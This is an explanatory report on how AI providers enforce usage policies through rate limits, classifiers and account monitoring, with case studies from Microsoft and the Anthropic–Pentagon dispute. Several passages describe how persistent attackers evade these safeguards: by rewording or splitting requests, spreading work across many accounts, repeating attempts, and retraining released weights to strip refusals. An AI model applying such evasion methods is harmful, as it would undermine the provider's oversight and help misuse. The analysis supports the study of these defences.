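# Usage policies, rate limits and abuse detection as safeguards for deployed AI models, and their limits

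## How hosted models are served and where a provider can intervene

Companies that run AI models for the public try to prevent misuse mainly through usage policies, rate limits and abuse detection. A usage policy is a company's written rules on how its models may be used, which bind customers by contract. A rate limit caps how many requests or how much text an account may send in a given time. Abuse detection covers all the automated and human methods a company uses to look for breaches of its rules. The misuse ranges from spam and fraud to malware, child sexual abuse material and help with biological weapons. Often one company writes the rules, builds the filters, sets their thresholds and decides whether they work. There is a serious argument that this falls short of governance, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the models are served.

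ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models, which stay on computers that the provider operates. A user sends a request and receives an answer without getting a copy of the model. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers free or paid access to it, and the developer is the company that trained it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both providers and developers. Each exchange (a request and its answer) passes through the provider's equipment, so the provider can inspect or stop it at several points.

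### The path of one request

A customer's software sends questions to Claude through Anthropic's API, its interface for programs. Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the customer. People using the chat website sign in instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the API returns an error if the key is malformed, revoked or expired, or if it is valid but lacks permission for the requested resource. At this point the provider knows whose account it is, how the customer pays and how the account has behaved before, so it can block a banned customer before looking at the content of the request.

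The quota check comes next. Anthropic measures requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, totalled across the customer's whole organisation. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) A customer who exceeds a limit gets an error and is told how long to wait. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the limits are meant to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". The check counts requests and tokens without examining what the text says.

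Content matters only after that point. A classifier is an automated system that scores an exchange for a kind of harm and can trigger a block. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of its most capable models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The provider can also take milder steps. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, when a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database of known abuse material.

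If the request reaches the model, the model itself may decline, because it was trained to refuse certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer's software receives such a refusal as ordinary text, but when a classifier intervenes, the software receives a machine-readable stop signal that can name the category of harm.

Classifiers can also act on the answer. Models usually send text piece by piece as they produce it, so a classifier may cut an answer off halfway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells customers to discard the fragment, but a customer with bad intentions has already received it. For users it suspects, OpenAI holds the answer back while it runs further checks, and shows no text if the answer fails them. This delays answers for suspected users who turn out to be harmless. By default, Anthropic's chat products pass many of the requests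 that Fable's classifiers block to a less capable Claude model and notify the user. API customers have to turn this on.

The categories in Anthropic's stop signal include cyber harm and biological harm. They also include help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so the same kind of filter can protect the company's market position as well as the public.

After sending a response, the provider may keep a record of the exchange. OpenAI stores prompts, responses and classifier scores in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, though approved customers can have their content excluded. Records like these let the provider examine many exchanges together, which it cannot do at any earlier step. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level problems. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own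 cloud service, uses software to look for signs of recurring abuse and takes a sample of exchanges when it finds them. AI models review the sample first, and authorised employees review it where necessary.

After a review, the provider usually acts on the account. Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, a customer organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk scores gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

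### Four functions, and a fifth thing that training does

It helps to sort these controls by what they do, because people often speak of "the safeguards" as if they were one object.

| Control | Function | What it works on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbids | The purpose of a use | Before any request, by contract |
| Rate limit | Bounds | Counts of requests, tokens or money | Before the model runs |
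| Classifier | Blocks | The content of one exchange | Before or during the answer |
| Account monitoring | Finds | The history of an account or a group of accounts | Afterwards |
| Trained refusal | Declines | The conversation as the model processes it | While the model writes |

A usage policy sets rules for the other controls to enforce and gives the provider contractual grounds for closing an account, but it does not stop misuse by itself. Account monitoring usually detects misuse too late to stop the exchange that raised the alarm, so its value lies in preventing further misuse.

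Trained refusals are a separate class of safeguard because they are part of the model. Changing them takes more training, or instructions in the system prompt that the model may not follow. A classifier is a separate program that the provider can retune independently. For example, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its own products on 6 August 2026, with the versions on other companies' clouds to follow.

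Any control that judges content or behaviour can produce false positives, where it flags a harmless exchange or account, and false negatives, where it misses a harmful one. Lowering the score at which a given classifier blocks requests will catch more harmful ones but also stop more harmless ones. Much of the difficulty is that people with very different intentions can use identical words. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the filters cannot distinguish law enforcement analysts who review threatening messages for their job from people with malicious intent.

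Anthropic calls Fable's blocks intentionally broad, and they also limit legitimate work. The company does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, and it warns people who do cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches to another model.

Providers also learn of false positives more easily than false negatives. A wrongly blocked customer can complain, and OpenAI's procedure for such complaints asks for the exact safety message and the time of the request. Someone who got harmful help has no reason to report it, so a provider learns of false negatives through tests, later investigation, or harm that has already happened.

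### Who is on the other side

Whether any of this works depends on the person trying to get past it. Three types make useful test cases.

The one-off user asks for something harmful once or a few times, from his own account and in plain words. He has no special skill or strong commitment, so a refusal may well stop him. Account monitoring is of little use here because there is no pattern to find. If the classifier misses his request and the model doesn't refuse it, he gets the harmful output.

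A persistent individual learns from each block, rewords her requests, breaks a task into parts that look innocent, and may open a new account when she loses the old one. She has time but little money. Her repeated attempts give her more chances to get past the classifiers, but they also leave a record of her activity.

An organised group has staff and a budget. It might be a criminal business, a state agency, or a rival company that wants to train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). It can spread the work over many accounts so that none looks odd, and it can pose as an ordinary corporate customer.

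OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists the behaviours that distinguish persistent individuals and groups: repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. OpenAI was announcing a monitoring product and had an interest in stressing the need for one, but the point holds because none of these behaviours shows up reliably in a single exchange. The types of user overlap, and a provider will rarely know at first which type it is dealing with.

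### Defence in depth

No provider relies on a single control. The usual reasoning, which engineers call defence in depth, is that a harmful request has to get past every layer, so several imperfect layers can together form a strong barrier.

Take an input filter, the model's trained refusals and an output filter, and suppose that each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If all three fail on the same requests, the extra layers add nothing and 10 per cent get through, a hundred times as many. The general formula is:

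P(all three miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Assuming independence means keeping each conditional term at 0.1. If a request that gets past one layer instead has an even chance of getting past the next, those terms rise to 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of requests get through. Each layer tested alone would still let through 10 per cent. The layers therefore have to be tested together, because multiplying their individual rates can't establish their combined strength.

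Different layers may well miss the same requests. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, some specially trained and some only prompted. If a classifier and the model it guards had similar training, a disguise that works on the model has a fair chance of working on the classifier too. This is an inference from their shared origin, not a measured result. A bigger problem is that attackers choose their requests. A 10 per cent miss rate is an average over some set of harmful requests, and a persistent attacker looks for the ones that every layer misses.

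The natural remedy is to combine layers that check different things. Rewording a request to resemble routine research may get it past two filters and the model's refusals, but it does not change how many requests the account has sent. That number matters because even the optimistic 0.1 per cent applies to each attempt. Someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

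### Where the provider's reach ends

All of this depends on the provider running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, with no key check, quota, classifier or log unless they install one. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, notes that the developer in effect cannot shut down systems that others build on released weights. The released model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can train it further to weaken them, and Partnership on AI recommends that developers test for this before release. The usage policy remains only as a licence, and the developer has no traffic in which to notice a breach.

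Access through a cloud company falls between full hosting by the developer and published weights. The model stays behind a service, but the developer may be unable to see how it is used. Microsoft states that customers' prompts and answers on its cloud are not available to OpenAI. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to logs or customers' prompts. This leaves monitoring to the cloud company. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS by default keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Its staff may read what the classifiers flag, but it does not share the retained text with Anthropic. An earlier version of the same document ruled out human review, so these terms can change within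 months.

However, a cloud company is not always in charge of the models offered through it. On a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic manages the rate limits directly, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

When people use a model through another company's application, the provider and that company see different information. A company that builds a tutoring app on a hosted model may have a hundred thousand users, whose requests can all reach the provider under one key. The provider has the text and its classifier scores but may not know which requests come from the same person. The app company knows who its users are but may never look at what they ask. To help with this, OpenAI offers the safety identifier, a stable code that the app company attaches to each user's requests, preferably scrambled so that it doesn't reveal the user's name. OpenAI recommends these codes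 but doesn't require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes passing on user codes optional.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an app company leaves out user identifiers, the whole organisation, including innocent users, may temporarily lose access because of a suspicious pattern. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible, but it still depends on the app company to keep that person from signing up again under another name.

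## Usage policies: what they forbid and what they can enforce

People accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using its services, and the company requires all users to follow its usage policy. The policy is a contract term rather than a law, a model licence or a technical block.

Unlike a law, a usage policy binds only those who agree to it. If a customer breaks the policy, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone as a state can. Usage policies often forbid what is already illegal. The first thing Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids is illegal activity, so someone who commits fraud with Claude breaks both the policy and the criminal law.

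With a model licence for published weights, the developer has no service to withdraw and must rely on the courts or on goodwill.

A technical block does not depend on the user's agreement, since a classifier stops an exchange whatever the user has promised. Anthropic also tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, and many breaches would never trigger a block. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review Claude's recommendation before a landlord rejects a tenant based on it. A landlord who skips the review breaks the rule, but the breach happens outside the exchange with Claude, which looks ordinary.

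### What the providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. The two companies agree about the worst uses. Both ban the sexual exploitation of minors, weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud and the promotion of violence. They differ more over things that are often legal:

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
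|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Bans it | Has no general ban, but forbids deception and misuse of personal data |
| Sexually explicit content for adults | Has no general ban, but forbids sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans it |
| Law enforcement | Requires OpenAI's prior approval | Bans decisions such as whom to investigate or charge, but allows legal research |
| Personal legal or medical advice | Requires a licensed professional's involvement where the advice needs a licence | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI contributed |
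| Training other models on the answers | Bans it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Bans it without Anthropic's permission |

Google's rules are less detailed. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. It found that Google had one general policy for all its generative AI products, which covered many subjects but had only a few specific clauses on each. It recorded no separate ban on weapons development and a single clause on tracking people without their consent. Google's general ban on illegal activity would cover some of the missing cases. The policy's December 2024 version also lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

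OpenAI and Anthropic also decide on exceptions to their own rules. OpenAI may exempt specific partners case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers if it judges the result safe enough. It also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and life-science work, but these adjust the technical safeguards for approved users without changing the rules.

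Ordinary users are told about policy changes but don't get to vote on them. OpenAI announced its latest changes 30 days before they took effect and keeps a public changelog. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice and keeps an archive of replaced versions, such as its *Usage Policy* (2024).

OpenAI's changelog also records a large change in enforcement. Until October 2022, customers needed the company's approval for applications they built on its models. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Ending prior approval was probably unavoidable for a product with millions of users, but for most customers enforcement now depends on OpenAI noticing a breach. The 2026 version of the policy again requires prior approval for national-security, intelligence and police users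 and for companies that resell direct access to the models.

New rules can follow from misuse that a provider has already found. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* attributes several of its changes to influence operations, weapons work and surveillance that the company saw over the previous year. For example, Anthropic now forbids planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw answers from. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* traces this rule to a case in Anthropic's threat report, in which a French advertising agency was behind about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. Anthropic says the fake outlets already broke its old rules and that the new section gathers scattered bans in one place.

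The update loosened some rules as well. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting, so a campaign may now use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages. Anthropic also removed automated publishing from its list of high-risk uses.

### The 2024 baseline and what has changed

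*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), by Kevin Klyman of Stanford University, provides a baseline for comparing usage policies. ("Acceptable use policy" is another name for a usage policy.) Klyman looked for binding restrictions from 30 developers of large general-purpose models, checking each developer's terms of service, then the licence of its main model, then any document that either of those referred to. He went through the policies line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them banned, which gave 127 categories. He then checked each policy against the list and counted a ban only where the wording was nearly identical.

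The policies varied widely. Anthropic's named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's 46 and that of Writer, a smaller company, 14. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, harm to children in only 21 and weapons in 7. Klyman's counts measure how much a developer spells out rather than how much it permits. Most policies also ban anything illegal, which covers child abuse material whether or not the policy mentions it, but his method doesn't count general clauses of that kind.

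Klyman concluded that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their decisions. In a shorter post with the same title, he cited a 2023 Stanford survey of ten leading developers. All ten published their rules, but only three explained how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Enforcement was weaker still for the 12 developers in his own study that published their models' weights. He noted that no court had tested the use restrictions in one common family of licences and that hardly anyone was paid to enforce them.

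He also pointed out that a company in a forbidden industry can negotiate a private contract. An arms manufacturer might be using a model legitimately under such a contract while regulators and the public rely on a published policy that forbids it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on their models, but Klyman found nothing in the Act that requires them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules go further and require providers to act against illegal uses, for instance by issuing warnings or suspending service.

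Some of this has improved. OpenAI and Anthropic now state publicly that they make exceptions and roughly why, though their policies don't list which customers get them or on what terms. Providers' policies still vary, as Klyman found. Davidson and colleagues found that all five providers banned illegal activity, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a section against developing weapons. Their method somewhat favours those two companies, because they took their categories from the two companies' terms and then looked for the same categories elsewhere.

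The same researchers noticed that some rules are in tension with the companies' own products. Anthropic treats healthcare as a high-risk use that needs human oversight, yet in January 2026 it launched a version of Claude for healthcare companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month, though its service terms said its services were not intended for diagnosis or treatment. These launches don't strictly contradict the rules, since a company can sell a product for a risky field and attach conditions to it. But the provider now earns money from customers whose compliance it is supposed to police.

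Davidson and colleagues also describe a case in which an existing rule failed to prevent abuse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, forbids users to compromise child safety and had said it would suspend people who used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Users made them anyway, and Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 such images in less than three weeks from 25 December 2025.

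### What a rule achieves without a filter

Still, a policy can prevent some forbidden uses even without a filter to enforce it. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when enforcement is patchy. A hospital or a bank has lawyers who read contracts, and it may drop a project because the terms forbid it, without the provider ever hearing of the idea. Individuals are less likely to do this, since few of them read the terms.

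The policy also helps a provider defend closing an account, because a customer who accepted the terms will find it hard to argue that it had no right to do so.

If the dispute reaches a court, the provider can cite the written rule as evidence that it never authorised the use. This helps it both to claim against the customer and to defend itself against a victim who blames it. Klyman observes that developers use these policies to shield themselves from liability. However, OpenAI's terms for individuals include arbitration, a private procedure, so many disputes may never reach a public court, and rulings on what the rules mean may stay rare.

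How far the threat of losing the service deters anyone depends on two numbers. Let G be what the customer gains by breaking the rule, L what it loses if the provider finds out, and p the chance that this happens. For someone who cares only about money, breaking the rule is a bad bet when

p × L > G

Suppose breaking the usage policy is worth $10,000 to a company that would lose $1 million if it lost access to the model. Any chance of discovery above 1 per cent should deter it. An anonymous person with a free account loses almost nothing if she is banned, because she can open another account the next day, so even certain discovery would hardly deter her. A criminal group in a country whose courts ignore foreign judgments is in much the same position, since it may lose some accounts but no one will collect damages from it.

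The other number, p, can also fall to almost nothing. If a contract forbids the provider from keeping or reading a customer's data, nobody can check whether the customer has broken its promise not to do X, so the promise may add little.

A penalty can deter the customer only if p is above zero, and p includes the chance that someone other than the provider finds out. The customer's employees know about the promise, and one of them may refuse to do X or go to a journalist. If X injures someone, the victim's lawyers may trace the injury back to the customer. The rule then makes clear that the customer was not allowed to do X, which would otherwise be open to dispute. So the promise has some value, but that value depends on leaks and accidents, and the promise adds nothing against a customer who fully intends to do X and can keep it secret.

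### When the customer is a government

Microsoft faced a situation close to this thought experiment in 2025, over a contract to provide cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. In May it said that its reviews had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. In August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft replied that its standard terms forbade such use and opened a new review.

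On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in a published message that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's account. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not read the customer's content. He also thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

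The rule gave Microsoft grounds to act against a powerful customer, but it acted only after outsiders told it where to look. Its own earlier review had found nothing. The sanction was also partial and late. Microsoft kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, which disappointed employee campaigners who wanted the whole contract ended. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first story, and an Israeli official said the army's operations had not suffered.

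Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense began with an open disagreement about the rules. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to the appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

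The Pentagon argues that a military must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not decide which operations go ahead. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts the government's evidence to the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The department also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of a mission.

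Anthropic considers the two forbidden uses unsafe and says it stated its restrictions openly. In its view, the department could have bought from another company but instead punished Anthropic for publicly refusing.

Two courts reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled largely for Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the designation was unlawful retaliation because Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial motive for it. She also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that enforcing contract terms in good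 faith is neither. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a second designation. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as manipulation, and held that the law requires no bad motive. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

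This reasoning turns technical enforcement, the feature that makes a usage rule effective, into a reason to exclude the supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. A model trained to refuse might make a defence system fail at the wrong moment, which a contract clause alone can't do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

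The case was still open on 20 November 2026. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November because it sees no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

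Even if Anthropic wins, its ordinary policy will remain a problem for defence companies. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining on television that the terms forbid weapons development, which is what many of the department's suppliers do. The terms do forbid it, and the clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions mentions government customers but not their contractors.

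OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon on different terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract rules out domestic surveillance of Americans and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI also claims that it can check compliance itself, because the models run only in the cloud, under classifiers it controls and with its own security-cleared staff involved. If so, OpenAI is better placed to check compliance than Microsoft was. But The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, which left the public to take its word for the rest.

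## Rate limits: what a cap on requests can and cannot stop

A rate limit only counts how much an account sends, so it takes little computation to run, but it treats a spammer and a hospital the same if they send the same amount.

One common way to do the counting is the token bucket, which Anthropic uses for its API. Imagine a bucket that holds up to B permits. Each request takes out one permit, and the provider adds r new permits a minute until the bucket is full again. A request that finds the bucket empty gets an error. An account that starts with a full bucket can therefore send at most

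B + rT

requests in T minutes. Despite the name, these permits are not the tokens of text that a model processes. (A provider can meter text in the same way, though, by taking out one permit for each token of text.)

Suppose B, the maximum burst, is 50 requests and r, the long-run pace, is 50 requests a minute. An account that has been idle can send 50 requests at once and then one every 1.2 seconds, which makes 100 in the first minute and 550 in the first ten. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. This amounts to a very small bucket, which prevents bursts without changing the long-run pace.

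### What providers count, and why

Providers usually apply several limits at once, and a customer who reaches any of them gets an error. The table shows the lowest and highest standard paid tiers that Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI listed for Astra on 24 November 2026.

| Limit | Anthropic, Start | Anthropic, Scale | OpenAI, Build | OpenAI, Grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
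| Tokens of text per minute | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 10 million in, 2 million out | 1 million | 40 million |
| Spending per month | $500 | $200,000 | $500 | $200,000 |

OpenAI also uses daily limits, and it counts images and minutes of audio for some models.

People who pay a flat monthly fee face a different kind of cap. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic gave most paying subscribers one allowance for each five-hour period and another for the week. The five-hour allowance returns in full five hours after the first message, rather than gradually like permits in a bucket. A June 2026 version of *Codex Pricing* listed the allowance for OpenAI's coding tool on the $20-a-month plan as 15 to 80 messages per five hours with GPT-5.5, depending on task size. By autumn, OpenAI priced extra use in credits per million tokens and still had both five-hour and weekly limits, according to its *Codex rate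 card*.

OpenAI gives three reasons for its API limits: preventing misuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its servers. Its example of misuse is flooding the API with requests to overload it, which is a different problem from using the model's answers to cause harm. Anthropic adds that limits help customers avoid spending more than they meant to. It also starts some new API customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse. For subscriptions, the only reasons Anthropic mentions for limits are capacity and fair access.

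How companies adjust these limits also suggests that capacity is their main concern. Anthropic generally doesn't count cached input, which is text stored from an earlier request that it can reuse with less computation. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80 per cent of them come from the cache. This exemption makes sense as a way to ration computing power, but caching text doesn't make it less dangerous.

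OpenAI restored a five-hour limit for its $20 plan in August 2026, after lifting it for several weeks. Mendes, in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, quotes the product's engineering lead as saying the limit would smooth the load on the company's computers and keep casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance. While the limit was off, OpenAI had also reset weekly allowances early several times to celebrate milestones such as gaining another million users. OpenAI would be unlikely to do this if it relied on the weekly limit to contain dangerous use.

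### Harms that need volume and harms that don't

The token-bucket formula also shows how long a given misuse would take. If it needs N requests, a single account with a full bucket can send them all in

(N − B) / r

minutes, or immediately if N is no larger than B. The example of 50 requests a minute is realistic for the recent past. *Claude API rate limits enterprise* gives it as Anthropic's limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on what was then its lowest tier. By 24 November 2026 the Start tier allowed 1,000 a minute for the same model and 4,000 for newer ones. If the bucket holds one minute's worth of permits, the delays come out as follows:

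| Requests needed | Delay at 50 a minute | Delay at 4,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None |
| 1,000 | 19 minutes | None |
| 100,000 | 33 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 4 hours |

A cap on requests constrains harms that need many requests. One is distillation, where a company copies a model's abilities by training on a large number of its answers. Another is mass spam, if every message has to be different. If the same message will do for everyone, the cap doesn't stop this, because the spammer can ask the model for it once and send it to a million people with ordinary software.

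A cap does little to prevent harms that require only one good answer, such as a working piece of malware or the solution to a problem holding up a weapons project. The provider can't fix this by lowering the cap, because a cap low enough to obstruct misuse that takes 20 requests would also block ordinary customers. Someone who spends an afternoon revising a job application with a chatbot may well send more than 20.

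For bulk misuse, the limits on text and money can matter more than the limit on requests. If each of a million answers is 500 tokens long, the Start tier limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 raises the minimum time for the job from four hours to about 21. The $500 monthly spending cap is stricter still. It allows a twentieth of a cent per request, so if the average cost is higher, the account will reach the cap before it finishes.

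However, the spending cap rises for customers who spend more. OpenAI automatically moves customers to its Grow tier once they have bought $500 of credits in total, which raises their monthly cap to $200,000. Such a cap would hold back a student with a stolen credit card better than a rival company with a research budget. All these limits also apply per account, so a group that opens a hundred accounts gets a hundred times the limit unless the provider links them.

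### Repeated attempts

A misuse that needs only one good answer may still take many requests if the provider's other safeguards block most attempts. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past them. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent after a hundred attempts, slightly better than even after about 700, 63 per cent after a thousand (the figure from the discussion of defence in depth), and 95 per cent after three thousand.

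A cap of 100 requests a day would spread a thousand attempts over ten days, but API customers' actual limits are far looser. At 4,000 requests a minute, all thousand attempts fit into the opening burst, and even at 50 a minute they take 19 minutes.

The delay doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work, so if nobody is watching, an attacker who keeps going will almost certainly succeed eventually. The delay is valuable if the provider can use the time to find and close the account, or to repair the weakness. If the provider has a 20 per cent chance of catching the attacker at the end of each day, an attacker capped at 1,000 attempts a day has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding before the provider closes the account. A cap of 100 a day lowers this to about 34 per cent. The 20 per cent is invented, but the comparison shows that a cap can do much more with monitoring than without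 it.

A delay can sometimes help even if the provider never notices the attempts. An attacker may get bored, and some harms have a deadline. Disinformation about an election, for example, is worth much less after the vote.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, and real ones usually aren't. Chance still plays some part, because models normally pick their words partly at random, so an attacker who sends the same prompt twice may fail the first time and succeed the second. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), which proposes a defence for small language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked), warns that its measured attack success rates may vary between runs even with the same code and requests.

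But if a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, the thousandth copy of a blocked request will fail just like the first. In an extreme case, one attacker in a thousand knows a trick that always works and the other 999 always fail. The average success rate is still 0.001 per attempt, but a randomly chosen attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, rather than the 63 per cent chance they would have if attempts were independent.

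Dependence can also help the attacker. The persistent individual learns from each refusal, so her fiftieth attempt may be much better than her first. If p rises as she goes along, 63 per cent is too low. The formula is useful for showing how quickly small chances add up, but not for forecasting a particular attacker's success.

### The cost to heavy users

When a provider tightens a cap, the first to notice are mostly its heaviest legitimate users. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions on 28 August 2025 and expected them to affect 5 per cent of users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that the company cited unprecedented demand and customers who shared accounts or resold access. Many developers objected that Anthropic was punishing them for what a few others had done.

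In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times on weekdays. According to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*, the company didn't formally announce the change, which came out through an engineer's post on X. Anthropic estimated that about 7 per cent of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, but a small share of users can account for a large share of the serious work. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* describes complaints of missed deadlines and stalled projects.

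The limits also change often enough to make planning difficult. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised weekly allowances for its coding tool by 50 per cent. In late August the company announced a permanent 25 per cent increase that would replace the promotion in September. This cut customers' existing allowances by about 17 per cent, and Anthropic acknowledged the reduction in its announcement. Reece (2026), a blogger who quoted the announcement, realised it was bad news only after reading it several times.

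None of these changes was a response to harmful answers. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* attributes the spread of explicit caps to rising infrastructure costs. Competition also affects caps. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but in July 2026 it kept the model in the more expensive plans with reduced limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* suggests that it did so because OpenAI had released a similar model at a third of the cost. If business needs can change a cap this easily, they can also change its value as a safeguard without anyone having made a decision about safety.

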